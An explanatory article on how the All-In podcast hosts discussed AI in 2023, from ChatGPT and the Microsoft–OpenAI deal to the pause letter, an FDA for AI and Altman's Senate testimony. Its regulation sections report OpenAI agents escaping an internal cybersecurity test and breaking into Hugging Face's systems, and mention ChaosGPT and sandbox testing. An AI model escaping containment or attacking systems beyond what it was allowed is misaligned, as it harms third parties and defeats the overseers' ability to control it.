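# The All-In Podcast on AI in 2023, from ChatGPT to the OpenAI board crisis

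## The hosts, ChatGPT and the contest between Google and OpenAI

All-In is a weekly talk show about business, technology and politics. Its hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are technology investors who also play poker together, as Lex Fridman said in the *Jason Calacanis* episode of his podcast. They started the show in March 2020, early in the pandemic. AI became a regular subject after the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text.

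Palihapitiya was an early executive at Facebook and then founded the investment firm Social Capital, which backed the AI chip maker Groq. Calacanis invests his own money in very young companies and hosts a second show, This Week in Startups. Sacks is a former PayPal executive who sold his company Yammer to Microsoft and runs the venture firm Craft Ventures. He later took a government post on AI. Friedberg joined Google in 2004 as one of its first thousand employees and worked on AdWords, its advertising system. He then founded The Climate Corporation, which Monsanto bought for about $1.1 billion.

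The hosts' financial and professional ties bear on what they say about AI. Friedberg, who discussed Google's prospects, had worked there, and its parent, Alphabet, helped finance his present company, The Production Board. Palihapitiya stood to gain from demand for AI chips. Sacks had worked with Elon Musk at PayPal, and he and Calacanis helped Musk at Twitter after the October 2022 takeover. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor in 2023.

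In January 2023, Slate published a critical article by Nitish Pahwa, *Elon Musk's Inner Circle Is Telling Us Exactly What It Thinks*, which argued that the program often falls back on familiar conservative talking points. The hosts spent the first ten minutes of their next episode on the article. When The Information asked for interviews, Calacanis replied that the podcast would speak for itself, and Sacks predicted on air that the resulting article would be a "hit piece".

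### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 its leaders set up a company under the nonprofit and sold investors a claim on the company's profits. They called it a capped-profit company because it limited each investor's return. The first investors could collect at most a hundred times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Fortune (2023) explained on 23 January that anything the company earned beyond what it owed investors and employees went back to OpenAI under the nonprofit's governance.

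The nonprofit's board ran the company, and its duty was to the mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. Definitions of AGI differ, but OpenAI's was autonomous systems that can outperform people at most economically valuable work (Fortune, 2023). The board had the authority to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. It could also dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023.

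### The first remarks, and Google's "code red"

The hosts first discussed ChatGPT on 3 December 2022, three days after its release. The episode notes from All-In (2022) show that they spent more than fifty minutes on Sam Bankman-Fried and his collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, then discussed press coverage of China, and reached ChatGPT only after an hour and ten minutes, for about a quarter of an hour. Friedberg had already used ChatGPT to produce a poem and a script, which Calacanis and Molly Wood, his co-host on another show, had gone through the day before in This Week in Startups' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a16z sunsets future.com + OK Boomer with Jack Raines* (2022). They also explained how OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly.

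In that quarter of an hour, the hosts said generative AI might replace many knowledge workers, disrupt search and set off a new cycle of investment, according to Summify's machine-written summary, *SBF's media strategy, FTX culpability, ChatGPT, SaaS slowdown & more*. ChatGPT passed a million users that same weekend, by Altman's count in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*.

So the hosts had named search as a target before they heard about Google's own reaction. In late December, Google's management reportedly issued a "code red", an internal alarm about the threat that ChatGPT and similar systems posed to its business. Google earns its money when people click on advertisements beside a list of links, and someone who gets a written answer has less reason to click on anything. But the models of the time, though they answered simple factual questions well, gave confident, false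 answers to many harder ones. Such errors were a bigger problem for Google than for a startup, because Google's users had trusted its results for two decades.

### Microsoft's ten billion dollars

On 13 January 2023 the hosts discussed a report that Microsoft would invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The discussion lasted forty minutes, according to the timestamps in All-In's notes, and they needed some of that time to work out the deal's complicated terms.

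The deal valued OpenAI at close to $29 billion, Fortune reported on 24 January. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back the new $10 billion and the $3 billion it had invested earlier. OpenAI would have to make about $17.3 billion in profit to repay that $13 billion, with $4.3 billion left for everyone else. According to Fortune (2023) on 10 January, OpenAI was losing money, had taken in roughly $35 million in 2022 and projected revenue of $1 billion by 2024. Even with $1 billion in profit every year, repayment would have taken more than seventeen years.

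Reports differed on Microsoft's share. Fortune's article of 23 January put it at nearly half of OpenAI's returns, up to a set cap. All-In Podcast Summary (2023), a site of machine-generated episode summaries, describes the hosts discussing a deal that could give Microsoft 49% of the company. The figures are consistent if Microsoft took 75% until it was repaid and 49% afterwards. The calculation below assumes this split and ignores the cap.

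| OpenAI's total profit to date | Microsoft's share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| $17.3 billion | $13 billion | $4.3 billion |
| $30 billion | $19.2 billion | $10.8 billion |

Much of the $10 billion would reach OpenAI as computing time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than as cash. The hosts discussed this early on, according to TubeGraph, another machine digest. Credits cost Microsoft less than cash. If $6 billion of the total came as credits, and a dollar's worth of computing cost Microsoft fifty cents to supply, Microsoft would have spent $7 billion to acquire a claim to $10 billion. Carpenter (2023), in *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech*, asked whether the other technology giants would follow. By the end of the year, Amazon and Google had both agreed to invest in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic,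 which buys computing from them.

The change in OpenAI bothered the hosts. Summify's *Microsoft to invest $10B in OpenAI, generative AI hype, America's over-classification problem* records them asking what had happened to a laboratory founded to make AI openly available. They recalled that Amazon's cloud division and the startup school Y Combinator had supported it as a charity, and that at least one early funder had been worried about Google's control of DeepMind, the British AI laboratory it bought in 2014. OpenAI was now financing itself through another company of Google's size. The hosts' complaint was fair with regard to money, and Fortune also wrote that Microsoft might capture most of OpenAI's profits for years. Their complaint was weaker with regard to control, if they thought the deal gave Microsoft a lot of it, as the summary implies, because the investment did not give Microsoft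 a seat on the nonprofit's board.

The board also had power over Microsoft apart from the division of profits. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology only while it fell short of AGI, so if the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose access to whatever came next. When it was considering a $100 billion supercomputer for OpenAI, Fortune (2024) pointed out that Microsoft had to hope for a model good enough to justify the expense but not quite good enough to count as AGI.

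Neither the profit split nor the AGI clause has survived. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its company into an ordinary one that issues shares, still under the nonprofit. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, then worth about $135 billion, or roughly ten times the $13 billion it had invested. It received them without OpenAI ever earning the $17.3 billion in profit. The AGI clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026).

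### Would Google lose search?

The contest became public in the second week of February. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the next day. Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard, Baidu's Ernie* that China's Baidu had promised a chatbot too. Bard then got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in Google's own demonstration. The All-In episode that followed, *The AI Search Wars*, has a segment on "Google's rough week" and nearly half an hour on how Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should hit back, according to its show notes.

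The hosts' most concrete argument was about cost. *The AI Search Wars* (All-In Podcast Summary, 2023) reports that they put a ChatGPT answer at about 30 cents and a Google search at 2.5 cents. A conventional search engine does most of its work in advance by crawling the web and building an index, whereas a language model has to compute every answer afresh, a fragment of a word at a time. The hosts concluded that the cost of an answer had to fall tenfold, to about 3 cents.

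The 30-cent figure was probably far too high. Altman had told Musk on Twitter in December that the average chat cost single-digit cents, and a chat usually contains several answers. Even at 9 cents, the gap with search is less than fourfold, and the price of running a model of a given quality has dropped steeply since. Cost was a real obstacle for a year or two, but it was never going to decide the contest between Google and OpenAI.

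Lost advertising revenue was the more serious worry, because cheaper computing would not fix it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, divides a search engine into a crawler, an index, a query processor and an ad engine, and expected language models to upend both its costs and its revenue. A paragraph that answers the question has room for fewer advertisements than a page of links, and its reader often needs nothing more. Business scholars call this kind of problem the innovator's dilemma: an established firm hesitates to sell the product that will replace its best one, while a newcomer with nothing to protect goes ahead. All-In returned to the idea in a later episode. According to TubeGraph's summary of that episode, search brought in between 85% and 110% of Google's profits. A share above 100% would mean that the rest of the company lost money.

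Palihapitiya suggested that Google respond by doubling its traffic acquisition costs, which are mostly payments to Apple and others for sending it searches, to hold its market share and keep competitors away from content. Alphabet's annual report lists about $49 billion in those costs for 2022 and an operating profit of about $75 billion, so doubling them would have used up close to two thirds of that profit. The plan was also legally dangerous, as a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had used such payments to maintain an illegal monopoly in search.

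By the end of March the hosts were prepared to argue it both ways. The episode of 31 March, All-In's *Is AI the next great computing platform?*, has a segment of about twenty-four minutes that makes the case for each company to win generative AI. (The notes also link to the pause letter, published that month.)

The case for OpenAI rested on its speed and a new product. A week earlier it had launched plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Instacart for groceries and OpenTable for restaurant bookings. Summify's *Is AI the next great computing platform?* (2023) concludes that ChatGPT could become a place where people start whatever they want to do online, and might matter as much as the smartphone or the internet. If people book a table inside ChatGPT, Google loses the search and the advertisement that went with it. Sacks offered a smaller example, a blog post he had written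 with GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as his research assistant and editor.

Friedberg and Palihapitiya gave the reasons why Google might fail to respond. *Is AI the next great computing platform?* (All-In Podcast Summary, 2023) reports that Friedberg pointed to regulators' scrutiny and bureaucracy, and Palihapitiya to middle managers who get in the way of new products. Friedberg's view deserves some weight because he had worked at Google, and he described it as a firm that could not easily move even though Alphabet had invested in his own company.

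Google had the better assets. In January the hosts had discussed some of them, including Gmail as a source of training data, the DeepMind laboratory and Google's own AI chips. Google also had the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and the podcast Acquired (2025) later traced how many of the field's leading figures had worked there. This history supports both sides of the argument, because Google had also trained many of the people it was now competing with, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023.

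Google presented a new model, PaLM 2, and a wider release of Bard on 10 May. Two days later the hosts treated them as a strong challenge to OpenAI because Bard could draw on the live web and Google's other services, according to Summify's *Google enters AI wars, Druck's warning, Trump crushes CNN & more*. ChatGPT's knowledge at that time mostly stopped in 2021. In February the hosts had found Google slow and badly placed, and a single product event was enough to make it look formidable to them, which suggests that the week's news strongly influenced their verdicts.

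### Where investors should put their money

The hosts are investors, and they kept coming back to what to buy. In January they called generative AI the hottest thing in Silicon Valley and a hype cycle like those for mobile phones and cloud computing. They meant that the technology was real but the prices were too high. OpenAI was the extreme case, valued at more than 800 times its 2022 revenue.

Palihapitiya advised startups to own data that nobody else has. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer strong general models, building on one gives a company no advantage, and its remaining advantages are private data and feedback from its own users. Sacks's blog post on a "give-to-get" model explained how a young company might acquire such data by giving customers access to a shared pool in exchange for contributing their own. The hosts also saw room for firms that put a convenient interface on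 somebody else's model. Their example was a tool for writing advertising copy, which came up as an investment, according to Summify's summary.

By 3 March the hosts were calling the rush into AI a frenzy. In All-In's *AI FOMO frenzy, macro update, Fox vs Dominion, US vs China* (2023), they discussed venture capitalists' fear of missing out for over eighteen minutes, with the investor Brad Gerstner as guest. That week OpenAI had begun to let developers build on the model behind ChatGPT for a fee, so anyone could now start the kind of company the hosts had described in January, but all of its competitors could use the same model.

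Caution about prices was sensible for most of these companies, but investors who passed on OpenAI because of it missed a large gain. In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, seventeen times the January 2023 figure that had seemed so high. The prediction of a new investment cycle, made three days after ChatGPT appeared, was right.

### The forecasts and the present

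On 19 May 2023, a day after OpenAI released ChatGPT as an iPhone app, Calacanis said that a mobile app would "ten x" the number of users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users later that year, more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman", October 2025) and 1.2 billion in September 2026 (OpenAI, "DevDay 2026 Recap", September 2026). The number of users did grow more than tenfold, but it is unclear how much of that growth the app caused, because OpenAI also released much better models over the same three years.

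By one measure, Google has nearly caught up with OpenAI. Its Gemini app, the successor to Bard, passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before, PPC Land (October 2026) reported in "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says". A monthly count includes people who open an app only once in the month, so ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are a much larger audience. Both apps have grown by about half in a year.

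Alphabet's search advertising revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, although the contest with OpenAI was expected to shrink it. By May 2026 Google also had a search bar that returns AI-written answers in place of links, a change that the innovator's dilemma predicts an incumbent will put off. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* is about this change. Publishers who used to receive the clicks have the most to fear from it. The hosts had touched on publishers in 2023, when they wondered whether lawsuits over training data would succeed.

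The forecast that ChatGPT would become a destination has held up better than plugins, the product that prompted it. OpenAI closed plugins in the spring of 2024 and brought outside services back into ChatGPT in another form in late 2025. One host predicted in January 2023 that Google would give its AI models away to protect search. Google has since released Gemma, a family of smaller open models, but has kept its strongest models closed.

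In December 2025, after Google had released Gemini 3 to strong reviews the month before, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. The podcast from the training company SmarterX named an episode after the code red that month. Google had turned the assets that the hosts listed in 2023 into products that worried OpenAI as ChatGPT had worried Google three years earlier. The managers and regulators who were expected to prevent this had only slowed it down.

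## The pause letter and the argument over an FDA for AI

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, was already in the news when the hosts argued over Google and OpenAI on 31 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

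The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. They also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

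The proposed pause was much narrower than a ban on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the day of the episode, explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The count now stands at 31,810. Musk's motives were open to question because he had incorporated xAI, his competitor to OpenAI, earlier in March.

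No lab agreed to pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore probably have paused for six months with little disruption, but it did not promise to. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini.

Three years later, in August 2026, employees of the leading AI companies revived the idea in an open letter about being able to slow development down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributed part of its success to careful wording, since the employees wrote of "pacing" AI rather than pausing it and asked for preparations, not an immediate stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are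 begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development because its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

On 31 March 2023 the hosts talked for about twenty-six minutes about reaching and containing AGI and the jobs that AI might destroy. The episode notes link to the pause letter and to a Reddit post, "I lost everything that made me love my job", from a forum for users of the 3D graphics program Blender. Two weeks later, Friedberg returned to the complaint of an artist put out of work. He thought the same tools would let one person create a whole fictional world and let each viewer explore it differently.

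### Auto-GPT and the wine tasting

In their next AI discussion, in *E124* on 14 April, the hosts discussed Auto-GPT, a working program that Toran Bruce Richards had put online on 30 March. It was an early agent, a program that lets a language model set its own next steps and act through other software. Sacks said it already had 45,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, including 10,000 gained overnight.

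Auto-GPT takes a goal from the user once and writes the later prompts itself, whereas a chatbot waits for the user's next prompt after each answer. The program sends the goal to GPT-4, which returns a list of tasks. Auto-GPT carries out the first task, for instance by searching the web or saving a file, and sends the result back to the model. The model uses that result to choose the next step and may add tasks to the list. The loop runs until the model marks the goal complete or the user stops it.

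A developer friend of Sacks told Auto-GPT that it was an event planner and asked it for a wine tasting that weekend in Healdsburg, in northern California, suitable for a group with children. The program found a venue with a lawn and space for bocce, and produced a schedule, a budget and a checklist. Sacks first said that his friend was going to book the venue, but later in the episode he said the friend had used Auto-GPT to book a wine tasting. It matters whether the program made the booking itself, because a person can reject a bad suggestion before spending any money.

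Such programs were weakest at tasks with many steps. When the conversation turned to AI-made films, Sacks said that getting from 90% reliability to 99% might take two years, and getting to 99.9% another two. The same problem affects agents. If a plan has twenty steps and any failed step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan about 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%.

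An anonymous user created ChaosGPT by telling Auto-GPT to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but got no further. One host recalled that its plan included staying within the law. Sacks called ChaosGPT a joke. Palihapitiya thought it was naive to dismiss the danger, because hackers still needed technical skill in 2023 and an agent might remove that requirement. He gave the example of someone telling an agent to exploit an unpatched flaw in Windows and bring down an airplane.

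### Four answers to the question of regulation

The hosts then argued about regulation for thirty-five minutes, according to the timestamps in the notes from All-In (2023). They began with a tweet by Palihapitiya that compared AI to drugs, aircraft and securities, which all need a federal agency's approval before they reach the public. He thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the best model for an AI regulator.

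The body Palihapitiya had in mind would operate at arm's length from the government, employ specialists and offer quick and slow routes to approval, as the FDA does. Developers could build whatever they liked but would have to submit an agent before releasing it. Examiners would run it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the internet, and watch what it did. Palihapitiya's staff had tested submitted code this way when he ran Facebook's platform for outside developers. He expected each review to take weeks. The government would require companies that rent out AI chips to enforce the body's decisions.

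Palihapitiya wanted a new agency mainly because he thought the alternative was worse. He said AI was certain to be regulated, and that without one, officials and judges would stretch old laws to fit it. He pointed to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. Congress had never managed to update it for social media, and he expected elderly Supreme Court justices to rewrite it. But in May 2023 the Court resolved a lawsuit against Google without ruling on Section 230, leaving the old law in place.

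Friedberg wanted the law to punish harmful acts, not restrict the tools. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, he said, and nobody restricts Microsoft Word even though people can forge letters with it. He also doubted that the government could enforce an approval requirement. Anyone with bad intentions would avoid Amazon's cloud and set up servers elsewhere, so the government would have to monitor and filter the open internet to stop them. Palihapitiya answered that the United States could block traffic from countries whose oversight it did not trust. Blocking a country's traffic would itself restrict the open internet, so Palihapitiya was conceding much of Friedberg's point.

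Friedberg also argued on economic grounds that more than 180 countries would not agree on one set of rules, and that those that did not regulate AI would get the businesses Americans were not allowed to build. Palihapitiya replied that countries did not need to agree, since Europe, Japan and Canada each have their own drug regulator and the rules overlap.

Sacks thought it was too early for an FDA for AI. He said that drug regulators have an accepted test, the double-blind trial, and that AI had nothing like it. His example was Auto-GPT, which had planned a wine tasting. He doubted that an examiner could review its code and guess what another user might do with it. ChaosGPT is a stronger example, because that malicious agent ran on the same code as the harmless wine-tasting planner.

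He was also defending what he called permissionless innovation, the freedom to build and release software without prior approval. He argued that a student in a dormitory can start a software company, but bringing a drug to market takes hundreds of millions of dollars. If founders needed approval from Washington, he said, it would go to big donors and the politically connected. The hosts returned to this worry when Altman proposed licences in May. Palihapitiya replied that drug trials are expensive because researchers have to give a compound to hundreds or thousands of people, which software doesn't require. His reply is fair on cost, but it doesn't address the concern about political influence.

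Calacanis shared Palihapitiya's worry about the danger of AI but, like Sacks, opposed government regulation. While they were talking, a developer tweeted that his agent could build and deploy a website with user logins. Calacanis imagined the same agent producing thousands of fake bank sites and causing a global financial collapse. Sacks replied that this scenario assumed capabilities that did not exist yet. Calacanis proposed that the AI industry regulate itself, as the film industry keeps the government out by rating its own films. Sacks also supported self-regulation, since OpenAI already had a safety team, and the two argued about who had thought of it first.

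Film ratings work because most cinemas enforce them. Large cloud companies could do the same for AI, but no company controls access to a model that people can download and run at home. The hosts discussed the idea again in July 2026, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Sacks, who had left his White House post on AI by then, gave five conditions for such a body to work, according to StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), a machine-made summary. FINRA is a stricter model than the film board, because brokers must belong to it by law and a federal agency supervises it.

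### GPT-4 on a hard drive

Friedberg's most specific argument was that GPT-4 took up a few terabytes by some estimates, so a person could keep it on a hard drive or an iPhone and run it on servers anywhere. OpenAI has never published the number of parameters, the trained values that make up the model, but a common outside estimate is 1.8 trillion. At two bytes each, they would fill 3.6 terabytes. That fits on a hard drive but not on an iPhone, since the largest one in 2023 held one terabyte.

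Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the parameters in fast memory next to its processors. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, had 80 gigabytes of such memory, so 3.6 terabytes would need 45 chips. At about $30,000 each, they would cost $1.35 million, not counting the rest of the machine or the electricity. Compressing the parameters to a quarter of their size would reduce this to a dozen chips, with some loss of quality. A criminal gang or a foreign government could afford that, but most people could not.

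They would also have needed the file containing GPT-4's parameters, which OpenAI kept on servers it controlled. Customers sent in text and got text back, so they had no copy to keep using when the company withdrew GPT-4 from developers in October 2026.

Friedberg's argument was stronger for open-source models, whose parameters anyone may download. Meta's first Llama model had leaked onto the internet the month before the episode. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta published a version of Llama that roughly matched the original GPT-4. An approval system that could control only closed models would therefore have held back that level of ability for about sixteen months. Whether such a delay is worth the trouble depends on how people use it, for instance whether they fix the software flaws a new model can find before everyone has access to it.

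Governments can monitor the training of AI models more easily than their use. A frontier model needs many thousands of chips in very large data centres, which is why the pause letter's signatories wanted governments to track big concentrations of computing power. Governments can also act against a single closed model. According to StationLM, the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and lifted them on 30 June 2026. Officials had only one company to deal with, which would not have been the case if the model had been a file copied onto thousands of hard drives.

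In May 2023 Friedberg said that regulators had no good way to track and approve models, and certainly would not in "5 or 10 years", once the models had moved onto people's own devices. All-In Predictions' *E129* (2025), a page that checks the hosts' forecasts, left this one undecided in November 2025 because it does not fall due until 2028 at the earliest. Apple was then running a model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices and sending harder requests to larger models on servers. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models and does not try to track every copy. A law of this kind could still largely work even if Friedberg is right about the devices.

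### What testers can do now

Sacks was right that no accepted test for AI existed in April 2023. A double-blind trial measures a drug's effect by comparing patients who get the drug with patients who get a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who got which. This method depends on the drug having a definite purpose, but a general model has thousands of uses and no placebo. Palihapitiya pointed out that companies negotiate with the FDA over what each trial should measure, and he was confident that experts from DeepMind and OpenAI could agree on measures for AI.

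Governments have since built part of what he wanted. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and its staff test leading models, often before release. They give a model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and measure how far it gets. This deals with Sacks's question about the wine tasting, because examiners no longer have to guess from harmless code what somebody might do with it. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the UK institute a paragon of government-backed testing and reports that Germany's new institute takes inspiration from it. Examiners can now measure many of the dangers, but unlike the FDA, the UK institute has no legal power to block a release, and nobody has agreed on a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

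The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against Palihapitiya's confidence in sandboxes. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that it happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. A public examiner would have to build a stronger sandbox than the model's own developer had. The break-in also raises a problem for Friedberg, who wanted to prosecute whoever uses a tool to do harm. Nobody appears to have told these models to attack Hugging Face, so it is unclear whom a prosecutor would charge. Sacks's objection that Calacanis was assuming capabilities that did not exist was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds.

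OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. LawAI contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped to handle such events.

### Agents and jobs

Calacanis had opened the episode with the example of a sales team. He argued that an AI agent could find likely customers, check them against a database, write to them and schedule a product demonstration, and that many of the people who did this work would lose their jobs. Sacks doubted that this would happen soon. He saw AI as a tool that made each worker more productive, and thought startups were years away from replacing entire teams because it is very hard to automate everything a sales rep, marketer or programmer does.

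Palihapitiya expected agents to need decades to replace good human judgment, but he no longer thought that programming required much of it. He said AI had done to code what it did to chess, by showing everyone the best move. A startup that used to need 40 or 50 people for its first product could now manage with three or four. His last fund had been $1 billion, and he wondered whether the next should be $50 million over four years. He wanted to finance hundreds of one-person teams that would use agents to rebuild the products of large software companies, which he thought they could do in less than a year. He also saw an obvious list of public companies to bet against.

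Friedberg made the most far-reaching prediction and gave no date for it. He said people might stop buying software because they could tell their phone what game they felt like playing and it would write the game on the spot.

Sacks's estimate has held up best. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still decide what needs doing and check the results. On a 2026 episode, Calacanis demonstrated agents working in his own business, according to Synopstream, another summary site. The hosts were still debating whether AI would destroy jobs on 29 May 2026, in a segment listed in the notes from All-In (2026) as "The Great AI Jobs Debate".

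Palihapitiya was right about programming but far too early about companies. In 2023 he expected his one-person teams in less than a year. In September 2024, according to All-In Predictions, he expected cheap AI replacements for the big business software suites within another 5 or 10 years. His advice on capital also turned out badly, at least for the companies that build the models. He had begun to think a $1 billion fund was too large, but OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025.

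His bet against software companies eventually paid off, but an investor who made it in April 2023 would have faced two years of rising prices first. Software shares fell sharply in early 2026 because investors doubted that the companies' profits would survive AI agents. According to Spoken Goods' *Epstein Files, Is SaaS Dead?* (2026), the businesses had not collapsed, but investors were paying less for the same earnings. In 2023 he had singled out Stripe, an online payments processor that he thought a rival could undercut with a tenth of the staff at a tenth of the cost. In July 2026 Stripe was strong enough to join the payments company Block in a bid for PayPal.

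## Altman's Senate testimony and the charge of regulatory capture

On 16 May 2023, a month after the hosts argued over an FDA for AI, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and asked for something similar. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of OpenAI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

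### What Altman proposed

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he was qualified to run such a scheme, Altman said he loved his current job.

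Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, which the agency could adjust as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems closer to AGI and that existing models did not need it.

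Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman cited a regulatory burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted existing regulators to oversee particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and not to regulate the technology itself. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's, but he warned that heavy rules could keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. He proposed letting people sue AI developers instead, which Marcus thought was too slow because a lawsuit can take a decade. The senators had therefore heard the main objection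 to Altman's plan, the risk of regulatory capture, three days before All-In made it.

### The episode of 19 May

The hosts called the episode "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators" and spent thirty-seven minutes on AI, according to the timestamps from All-In Podcast (2023). Sacks gave the harshest reading, saying "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture," as quoted in All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators*. On this view, Altman was planning ahead. Congress was likely to regulate AI at some point, and a company that volunteered early could help write the rules and protect its lead.

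Palihapitiya, who had proposed the FDA model in April, still favoured thoughtful oversight. He said that for the first time in modern history, Silicon Valley was more cautious about a technology than Wall Street. If he was right, worry about AI was too widespread to be one company's tactic.

Friedberg argued again that nobody can police models once they run on people's own devices, and he said the models were getting smaller and spreading. The show notes link to one example, MPT-7B, an open-source model that the startup MosaicML said it had trained in nine and a half days for about $200,000. Summify's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* likens overseeing such models to auditing every upgrade of Linux, the free operating system that anyone may modify.

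The hosts also discussed the comparison with nuclear technology. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham had pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Altman had agreed that AI should work the same way. The comparison suits the largest models best. A reactor stays in one place and needs fuel that governments track. Similarly, a frontier model needs a data centre full of chips that governments could track, but a smaller model such as MPT-7B does not.

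Nuclear power is also a warning about licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were major reasons, but new companies can nearly stop entering a licensed industry even if nobody planned it.

The discussion ended with an insider's account of the White House's AI summit, where Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic on 4 May. According to Summify, the hosts discussed Harris's part in the administration's approach and mentioned a former chief technology officer under President Obama as the sort of experienced person AI oversight would need. The guest list gave some support to Sacks's suspicion, since all four companies sold closed models and no developer the size of MosaicML was there.

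### Two claims in one charge

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, often by keeping out their competitors. The best-known account of it is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation and benefits from it, because a few firms with a great deal at stake lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. He considered control over the entry of new rivals one of the main things industries want from the state. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

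Hawley was thinking of an agency that starts out independent and drifts towards the industry. Sacks meant something closer to Stigler's theory, in which the industry gets the rules it wants from the start.

Sacks claimed both that Altman wanted licensing in order to block OpenAI's rivals and that licensing would block them. Either claim could be true without the other. The first is about motive, so the evidence for it would be private messages, or lobbying for details that hurt competitors more than OpenAI. The second depends on what a licence costs, which models need one and how many new companies enter the market afterwards.

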